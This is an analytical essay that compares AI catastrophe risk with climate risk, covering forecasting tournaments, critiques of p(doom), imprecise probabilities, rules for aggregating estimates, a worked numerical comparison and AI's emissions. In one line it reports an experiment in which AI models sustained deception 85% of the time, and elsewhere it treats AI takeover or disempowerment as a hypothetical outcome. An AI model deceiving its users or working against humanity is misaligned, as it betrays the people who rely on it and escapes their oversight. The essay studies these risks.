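Two people can give the same probability based on very different evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. That person might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. Someone who had seen all six faces and counted two stars would give the same answer. Seeing one more face would change the first person's estimate to 1 in 2 or 1 in 4, but the second person's estimate would stay the same because they have already seen every face.

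Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from not knowing the odds, rather than from chance. Climate estimates start with odds that people know fairly well, but their final steps depend on odds that nobody knows.

### What lies behind each estimate

Thermometers, satellites and well-tested physics support the estimates of how much warming carbon causes, but estimates of the chance that warming tips a climate system also depend on researchers' judgement. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* estimates the chance of tipping at least one of four systems: the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon rainforest and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. The researchers ran a model with 11,000 combinations of settings on each of nine temperature paths per emissions scenario. Their probability is the share of runs in which at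 least one system tips, so it depends on the settings they allowed. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* found that the chance of crossing a threshold changed when the researchers assumed a different distribution for where the threshold lies.

Anyone who disagrees with these assumptions can change them and rerun the model, but nobody can do the same for the chance that the survivors of a collapse fail to rebuild, which is where Ord and Halstead mostly differ. The physics still limits how much their judgement matters. If the chance of at least 4°C of warming this century is at most 10%, and milder warming carries no existential risk, then the existential risk from this century's warming can't exceed 10%, even if 4°C were certain to cause an existential catastrophe.

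AI estimates have no such ceiling, because powerful AI now looks likely to arrive. Some measurements exist, such as an experiment cited by Lohn in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. But nobody knows when a model would begin deceiving people in ordinary use, or how society would react.

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger AI disasters from the smaller ones in Tetlock's project. But the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has killed too few people to establish a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

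### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

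| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If these were four independent tests, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results came about largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to a single test that favours the experts' view by about 3 to 1.

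Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so the shortfall doesn't affect temperatures yet, but it is bad news for any plan that relies on removing carbon later. Climate forecasters have sometimes been too pessimistic about technology as well, and earlier models badly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper.

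Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields. They were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better AI scores may partly reflect a general expectation that technology moves fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the present trend continues. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

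The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This removes a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI to the experts' 3%, which is that better forecasters see less danger. It gives no reason to prefer the 3% either. Accuracy was measured on 38 questions, many of them uneventful, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship.

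The wrong forecasts about AI, like other news about its abilities, are mainly a reason for people to raise their risk estimates if those estimates were low because capable AI seemed far off. One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Skill on short-run questions doesn't guarantee skill on long-run ones for AI forecasters either. They have probably caught up with superforecasters on short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Harford reports that the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. That figure is useful to have on record, but accuracy on short-run questions doesn't make it reliable.

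### Forecasts of AI since 2025

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that their six-month predictions would have done well if stretched to between six and 18 months.

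Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

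Todd says he erred partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

Some forecasts held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at predictions for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

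So there is decent evidence for moving the dates in AI forecasts earlier, particularly those from superforecasters. Multiplying everyone's p(doom) by a correction factor would be a mistake, because Todd scored forecasts of ability and revenue, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers. The small economic effects also give some support to the view that AI's effects will lag far behind its abilities.

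### The case against using AI extinction estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that the forecasts may interest academics or companies. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree, and that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways, none of which works for AI existential risk.

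One way to estimate a probability is from past cases. Insurers have records of millions of drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change a risk estimate by 20%. There are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the Industrial Revolution or animal extinctions are similar enough to help estimate the risk.

When there are no past cases to count, a forecaster can use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should hit, and physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no similar theory of how technology and governments will develop.

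That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. The written reasons were mostly speculation, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A participant who commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten was also unimpressed, and said one member of his group believed humanity could end only if God decided it.

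Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events, so a good record may not make up for weak reasons. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. With the squared-error scoring that tournaments often use, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which was better. So someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could keep an excellent record.

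They overstate the case when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. They get a trillion by assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough for a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores better, and about 800 are enough if every event has a true probability below 1%. A tournament could ask 800 questions, but most would have to be about things other than AI disasters, and skill at those might not carry over.

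Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side.

Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. If a figure that high can sound reassuring, it adds little information to the vague fear it was based on.

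Most of this also applies to the last step of the climate chain, which lacks past cases and a theory. But the argument for cutting emissions doesn't depend on Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate, because heat deaths and crop losses already support it. The argument for halting AI development depends much more on the chance of catastrophe, so a worthless estimate of that chance would weaken it more.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since proposed an alternative. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. In it, they decline to give probabilities and want governments to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis and announces a book for 2027.

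The AI Futures Project, a rival group of forecasters, answers them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that some risks can be dismissed as speculative. Events since then have supported both sides. By the group's own estimate, AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress, but the wider economy has hardly changed.

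### Whether a government can do without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to spend on it. Suppose a measure costs $c$ and would cut the probability of a disaster by a fraction $r$, and the disaster would cost $L$. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worthwhile if the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

A measure that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion disaster pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Officials who accept those figures and still reject the measure as too expensive are acting as though the chance were lower, even if nobody has written that down. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that written probabilities let people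 see later who was right about AI progress.

But the hidden number is only a limit, and officials may have other reasons to refuse. They may doubt $r$, which is especially hard to estimate for AI. A reader of the original essay pointed out that climate policy has a fairly clear baseline, because companies have no reason to care about their emissions without an incentive. AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway because customers want that, so it is hard to say what would happen without a safety policy.

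Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, so a policy should also make sense if the risk is high. A ban on new AI models probably fails the first condition, and leaving companies to themselves probably fails the second. Many measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, could meet both. Deciding on an expensive measure that meets only one requires judging how likely the catastrophe is.

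### Ranges instead of single numbers

That judgement can be a range. An imprecise probability has a lower and an upper value, which can be read as a buying price and a selling price. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, someone who is sure the probability is 10% would buy the ticket for anything under 10 cents and sell it for anything over. Someone less sure might buy only below 2 cents and sell only above 40, which gives a range of 2% to 40%. Someone who knew nothing at all would have a range of 0% to 100%.

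Kriegler, Hall and colleagues used this method in 2005 and 2006 for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009). They asked scientists how likely it was that warming up to 2200 would make each of five large changes inevitable, even if the change itself took much longer. The changes were a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific. Of the 52 participants, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined.

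The ranges were very wide, and a third of them spanned at least 50 percentage points. The lower ends were still informative, and the researchers combined them into a minimum probability that at least one of the five changes would start.

| Warming above the level of 2000 | Minimum, most cautious weighting | Minimum, equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0% | 10% |
| 2–4°C | 16% | 36% |
| Above 4°C | 56% | 69% |

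The cautious column shows the lowest probability that results when each scientist's weight can vary from zero to double the normal weight. The upper ends were almost all 100%, so they are uninformative. The lower ends are still too high to treat such changes as remote at higher temperatures, although the scientists disagreed widely about the details. Scientists who volunteered may have been more worried than their colleagues, and the probabilities are for physical changes, not for mass death or collapse.

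Lohn proposes something similar for AI. Experts would divide 100% into the strength of their evidence for a catastrophe ($C$), the strength of their evidence against it ($N$), and ignorance. The ordinary probability is then

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

A p(doom) of 25% could come from 25% evidence for catastrophe, 75% against and no ignorance, or from 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn shows that the worried group and the sceptics in the institute's follow-up study, whose probabilities were 250 times apart, could mathematically have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe. They would then have differed only over the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the two groups, but a single number can't rule it out.

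Lohn knew of nobody who had tried this for AI risk. Its drawbacks are that people have less practice with such questions and that different rules for combining the answers can give odd results. Ranges also settle fewer arguments. If an honest range were 0.1% to 30% for AI and 0.001% to 0.5% for climate change, the overlap would mean that the ranges alone couldn't establish which catastrophe was more likely.

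### Combining estimates that disagree

People usually want a single estimate from a group, and the method of combining the individual estimates can affect the result as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five and take the fifth root | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | The same with odds, then convert back | 3.5% |
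| Median | Take the middle estimate | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the five and divide by five | 13.2% |

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the five experts is correct and has no idea which. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, but the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points.

A geometric mean makes sense if the experts have studied the same evidence and tend to be wrong by a factor, so that one who is ten times too high cancels out one who is ten times too low. It works better with odds than with probabilities. The geometric mean of the five chances of escape is 84%, which adds up to only 87% with the 3% chance of disaster. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead makes the two chances add up to 100%. It also gives the same answer whether the experts adjust for new evidence before or after someone combines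 their views, as long as they agree on how strong that evidence is.

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or meant to shock, because it stays at 5% even if the expert with the highest estimate raises it from 50% to 90%. The median forecast was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's in the tournament's first results.

A single very low estimate can sharply reduce a geometric mean. Six of the people who filled in Carlsmith's chain, including Carlsmith, gave overall figures of 65%, 30%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 0.4%, which have a geometric mean of 6.7%. Adding Thorstad's 0.00002% cuts the geometric mean to 1.1%, while the arithmetic mean only falls from 19% to 16%. Kriegler and colleagues tried several rules for combining estimates and preferred averaging because it handled such outliers best.

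Bates took the other side in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry. It put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, on the grounds that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion of the essay, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as the default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple means.

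That argument is strongest when the spread reflects one person's uncertainty. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9% should bet as if it were 10%, because that is how often such bets would pay off. Bates's essay emphasises that the risk is probably small, which may well be true, but most of the danger comes from the less likely case where it is large.

An analyst has to use the same averaging rule for both risks. Ord's 1 in 1,000 and Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for climate change have an arithmetic mean of about 0.05% and a geometric mean of 0.01%. Using the five invented AI estimates, AI is about 260 times as likely as climate change to cause the catastrophe if both risks are averaged arithmetically, and about 300 times as likely if both are averaged geometrically. Using the geometric mean for AI and the arithmetic mean for climate change lowers the ratio to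 about 60, while the reverse raises it to about 1,300.

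## A worked comparison, and where the two risks overlap

The same beliefs about both dangers can make AI four times or 300 times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, depending on which outcome is counted as one. The example below runs to 2100. All of its inputs are invented to show the arithmetic, though some are close to published estimates.

For climate change, assume that:

- Warming has a 5% chance of reaching 4°C or more. If it does, there is a 10% chance that it kills at least 10% of humanity.
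- Warming has a 95% chance of staying below 4°C. In that case there is a 0.5% chance that it kills that many.
- In a fifth of these disasters, the deaths come within five years. One disaster in a hundred permanently ruins humanity's future.

For AI, assume that:

- There is a 4% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity. In 90% of those cases the deaths come within five years, and in half of them the loss is permanent.
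- There is a further 1% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity without mass death.

The chance that climate change kills at least 10% of humanity is then

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.005 = 0.00975$$

or 0.975%. Nearly half of it comes from warming below 4°C, which is much less dangerous but much more likely. The existential risk from climate change comes to about 1 in 10,000, between Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and Halstead's of 1 in 100,000. The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years comes to 3.6%, between the 2.1% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

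### One set of beliefs, three ratios

The last two columns of the table are for a sceptic about AI, who accepts all the climate inputs but puts the chance of mass death from AI at 0.1% and rules out disempowerment without mass death.

| Outcome by 2100 | Climate change | AI | More likely cause | AI (sceptic) | More likely cause (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity dies | 0.975% | 4% | AI, 4 times | 0.1% | Climate, 10 times |
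| 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.195% | 3.6% | AI, 18 times | 0.09% | Climate, 2 times |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.00975% | 3% | AI, 300 times | 0.05% | AI, 5 times |

The five-year limit removes 80% of the climate disasters but only 10% of the AI ones. Counting only permanent losses removes 99% of the climate disasters and 50% of the AI ones, and it also adds the 1% for disempowerment. That 1% can be added here without double counting because it excludes mass death. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, in general, extinction, collapse and disempowerment can overlap, so separate estimates for the three may not add up to the total.

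On the sceptic's numbers, climate change is more likely than AI to cause either death toll. AI remains the more likely cause of existential catastrophe only because the sceptic assumes that half of all AI disasters are permanent, compared with one climate disaster in a hundred. A one-in-two chance of permanence is plausible if an AI works against the survivors, but much less plausible if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a plague, because people could then rebuild much as they could after a famine. If fewer than about 10% of the sceptic's AI disasters were permanent, climate change would be the more likely cause of every outcome.

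### The inputs that matter most

Changing one of the original inputs at a time shows how much each affects the answer.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | AI-to-climate ratio, 10% of humanity dies | AI-to-climate ratio, existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 4°C or more | 5% | 2% to 10% | 5.8 to 2.8 | 430 to 210 |
| Chance of mass death at 4°C or more | 10% | 1% to 30% | 7.6 to 2.0 | 570 to 150 |
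| Share of climate disasters that are permanent | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 4.1 throughout | 3,100 to 31 |
| Chance of mass death from AI | 4% | 0.1% to 12% | 0.1 to 12 | 110 to 720 |
| Share of AI disasters that are permanent | 50% | 10% to 90% | 4.1 throughout | 140 to 470 |
| Chance of disempowerment without mass death | 1% | 0% to 10% | 4.1 throughout | 210 to 1,200 |

The ratio of AI risk to climate risk depends most on the chance of mass death from AI when the measure is the death toll, and on the share of climate disasters that are permanent when the measure is existential catastrophe. There is little evidence about either. The chance of 4°C of warming, which climate scientists have studied by far the most, changes each ratio by only a factor of about two. Better climate models would therefore do little to settle the comparison.

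With the original AI inputs, AI would be about three times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, even if every climate disaster were permanent. With the sceptic's AI inputs, climate change would be the more likely cause if more than about 5% of its disasters were permanent.

The example can also show how likely mass death from AI must be for the two risks to be equal. If disempowerment without mass death is impossible and the other inputs stay the same, they are equal at about 1 in 100 for the death toll, 1 in 460 with the five-year limit and 1 in 5,000 for existential catastrophe. AI is therefore the greater risk on every outcome for anyone whose estimate is well above 1 in 100, and climate is for anyone whose estimate is well below 1 in 5,000. Between those values, the ranking depends on which outcome is compared.

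### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

The comparison so far leaves out that each risk could make the other worse, and that both could contribute to disasters such as nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

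Ord measures a risk factor by how far the total existential risk would fall without it. If $X$ is an existential catastrophe and $F$ is the level of the risk factor, its contribution is

$$P(X \mid F_{\text{now}}) - P(X \mid F_{\text{min}})$$

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord estimates that great-power war contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, over ten times his estimate for climate change. He doesn't list war separately in his table because the damage would come through other risks listed there, such as engineered pandemics and AI.

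Climate change might add more existential risk through war than it does directly. Suppose great-power war contributes one percentage point of existential risk, and that this would be a twentieth smaller without climate change. Climate change then adds 0.05 percentage points through war, five times its direct risk in the worked comparison. Including this lowers the ratio of AI risk to climate risk for existential catastrophe from about 300 to about 50. AI might also make war more likely, but adding another 0.05 points to its 3% would hardly change the ratio.

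Nobody knows whether a twentieth is about right. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues published the judgements of 11 experts on climate and armed conflict within countries. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They gave a 26% chance that warming of about 4°C would substantially increase the risk. But these estimates are for conflicts within countries, which are very different from a war between the United States and China.

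The wars that most worry researchers of existential risk would probably start over Taiwan or Ukraine, or through a false alarm, and climate change is not an obvious cause of any of these. It might matter more between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and share rivers and heatwaves. Climate change could also raise the risk of war indirectly. A 2018 model by Seth Baum and colleagues lists 14 ways a nuclear war could start, and governments have defused all of the roughly 60 past incidents that might have led to one. If hunger, migration and resentment over climate damage left governments less able to defuse such incidents, the risk of war would rise even if no one was fighting about the climate.

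Food is the most discussed link between warming and political collapse. Beard and Kemp build on work by Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood, who traced how climate change could cause food shortages that lead to unrest, migration and conflict. Conflict can then make the next shortage worse, because people at war tend to neglect farms, forests and fisheries. However, most studies project that the world will produce more food in 2050 than it does now, so local famines caused by poverty or bad government seem more likely than a worldwide shortage. Sudden shocks to several harvests at once are a bigger worry than changes in the average yield.

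80,000 Hours has guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks is at most about ten times its direct risk, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Its estimate of the direct risk does little to support that multiplier, since climate change might weaken many defences against other threats even if it could hardly kill everyone by itself. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that some earlier work understated the case for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk. Both positions are compatible with a large indirect effect, but neither includes a measurement of it.

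Climate change could also make AI more dangerous. Governments struggling with disasters at home might cooperate less on AI safety, or rush to build AI in the hope that it will rescue the economy. Some people already argue for building AI because they hope it will fix the climate. Hattiangadi and colleagues criticise the promise that beneficial AGI will do this, since they see little reason to think anyone could build it in time.

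If the most dangerous period for AI comes in the next ten or twenty years, the worst warming will come too late to influence it much. Climate change would matter more as a risk factor for AI catastrophe if advanced systems took until the 2070s to arrive.

The influence can also run the other way. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI of 2022 could already act as a risk factor, without being anything like AGI. They expect an arms race in AI to make countries less willing to cooperate, including on matters unrelated to AI. It might also discourage safety precautions and divert money from addressing other dangers. Some researchers call such harms structural risks, because they come from how AI changes the world around it, even when no system malfunctions or is misused. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so they don't establish whether AI makes other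 risks worse overall.

### AI's effect on emissions

AI contributes to warming mainly through the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that generating this electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, that was 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, and AI caused only part of it.

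The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people now use AI for video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

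In its newest outlook, the IEA puts the 2030 figure slightly higher, at about 1,000 terawatt-hours, and expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by then (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions will depend heavily on where companies build data centres. In 2030, gas is likely to supply about 60% of their electricity in the United States, and coal nearly half in China, while renewables supply around 70% in the European Union.

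Critics think the IEA's numbers are too low. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, estimates that AI may already emit more over its whole life cycle than all international aviation. The IEA's 180 million tonnes cover only electricity from the grid, while a life-cycle estimate also counts making the chips and building the data centres. Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, finds that manufacturing adds considerably to the total. He also argues that the mere expectation of huge demand leads power companies to build new fossil-fuel plants and keep old ones open. If he is right, some of the damage will happen even if demand for AI is lower than expected.

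Comparisons with countries can make data centres' emissions sound larger or smaller than they are. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that about 400 of the largest American data centres emitted more in a year than Denmark. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives that total for the year to April 2025, which is less than 0.1% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. Most of the AI boom came after April 2025.

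As a rough calculation, if data centres emitted 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every year until 2100, the total would be about 26 billion tonnes, which the world now emits in eight months. That would add roughly 0.01°C of warming, and ten times as much would add a little over 0.1°C. In the earlier table of emissions paths, the larger amount of warming would raise the chance of 4°C from 2.4% to about 3.1%. A rise of that size in the worked comparison would increase the chance that climate change kills a tenth of humanity from 0.975% to about 1.04%.

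Even this probably overstates the change, because some climate projections already include data centres. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's outlook projects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although emissions might have peaked in 2025. The same outlook includes the forecast of data-centre growth, so adding AI's emissions to its 2.4°C would count them twice.

AI could also reduce emissions, for instance by finding methane leaks, running heating systems more efficiently and choosing better routes for lorries. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it expected data centres to emit that year. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's figure for the saving as a share of energy-related emissions, about 5%. But the IEA said nothing yet ensured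 such wide use, and people might cancel out the gains, for example by switching from public transport to self-driving cars.

The IEA's 2026 analysis suggests that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3%. Each effect could be larger than the energy data centres themselves use, and the two could nearly cancel out, so it is unclear whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. An AI breakthrough in clean energy, or an economy that AI made several times larger, would make all these projections useless.

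Hattiangadi and colleagues fear that the race to build AGI could hasten a climate tipping point, and say that AI will soon account for 3% of global energy consumption. The IEA's 3% figure is for the share of electricity used by all data centres, and their share of total energy use is less than 1%. An extra hundredth of a degree of warming could in principle tip a system that was already close to its threshold, but so could the warming from any other source of emissions that size.

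### Counting a death with two causes

Suppose harvests fail across South Asia and two nuclear powers put their forces on alert. An AI warning system then mistakes a missile test for an attack, and the war that follows kills a billion people. A climate researcher and an AI researcher would each include this disaster in their own estimate, so adding the two estimates would count the same deaths twice.

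If $C$ is a catastrophe in which climate change plays a part and $A$ is one in which AI does, the correct total is

$$P(C \text{ or } A) = P(C) + P(A) - P(C \text{ and } A)$$

If, to use invented numbers, the probability of catastrophe is 1% for climate change and 4% for AI, and both figures include the same 0.5% for shared disasters, the total is 4.5%. Adding the two figures gives 5% because it counts the shared disasters twice. That error is small relative to the total, but the shared disasters make up half of the climate estimate and an eighth of the AI one, so how people assign them changes the climate estimate by a much larger proportion.

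One rule assigns each disaster to its main cause. Another measures how far the total risk would fall if one hazard disappeared. That figure depends on whether the shared disasters need both hazards, as in the war above, or whether either would have been enough.

| Rule | Climate change | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, added together | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Main cause, if that is AI | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
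| Main cause, if that is climate change | 1% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Fall in risk, if both causes are needed | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Fall in risk, if either cause is enough | 0.5% | 3.5% | 4% |

Only the main-cause rule produces risks that always add up to the true total, so it is the better choice for a table like Ord's. But people have to decide which cause was the main one, and they could reasonably disagree about the South Asian war. The rule also understates the role of anything that often contributes to disasters but is seldom the main cause, which may be true of climate change.

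The fall in risk from removing a cause is more useful for deciding what to prevent. If a disaster needs both causes, removing either one stops it, so both deserve full credit, even though the sum then exceeds the total. If either cause would have been enough, removing only one doesn't stop the disaster, so neither gets credit for it.

This rule needs a clear definition of "removing" a hazard. Nobody can undo the warming that has already happened, so the climate figure might refer to a world without any further warming. Removing AI altogether would also remove the vaccines and early warnings it might have provided, so the total risk could conceivably rise.

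The main-cause rule attributes all deaths caused by AI's emissions to climate change, while the other rule counts them toward both risks. With emissions of 350 million tonnes a year, the second rule would add less than 0.01 percentage points to AI's 4% in the worked comparison.

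## From probabilities to funding

Even if everyone agreed that an AI catastrophe was 100 times as likely as a climate catastrophe, it wouldn't follow that the next dollar should go to AI. A donor needs to know how much harm that dollar would prevent. In the terms of the earlier cost-benefit test for governments, a measure that costs $c$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the probability $p$ of a loss $L$ avoids, per dollar, an expected loss of

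$$\frac{r\,p\,L}{c}$$

Suppose two disasters would be equally bad, and a donor has $1 billion to spend on one of them.

| Spending $1 billion on | Original risk | Share of the risk removed | Fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| The smaller risk | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 percentage points |
| The larger risk, if it is harder to reduce | 10% | 0.005% | 0.0005 percentage points |

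If the money removes 1% of either risk, it does 100 times more good against the larger one. If it removes 1% of the smaller risk but only 0.005% of the larger, it does twice as much good against the smaller one.

A catastrophe probability also leaves out much of what climate spending achieves. Bressler estimates that holding warming to 2.4°C instead of 4.1°C would prevent about 74 million deaths by 2100. Even if a climate catastrophe killed everyone alive, Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of one implies an expected toll of 8 million. Warming of 4.1°C is now unlikely, so further cuts in emissions would save far fewer than 74 million people. Still, a donor who counted only the catastrophe would miss a large benefit. Work on AI safety may also prevent ordinary harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

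### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Donors can seldom estimate $r$ directly. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped to popularise a shortcut that splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

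From left to right, the factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the people already working on a problem have probably taken the best opportunities. If doubling the budget always solves the same share of a problem, a dollar achieves a thousand times as much in a field with a $1 million budget as in an equally important one with a $1 billion budget.

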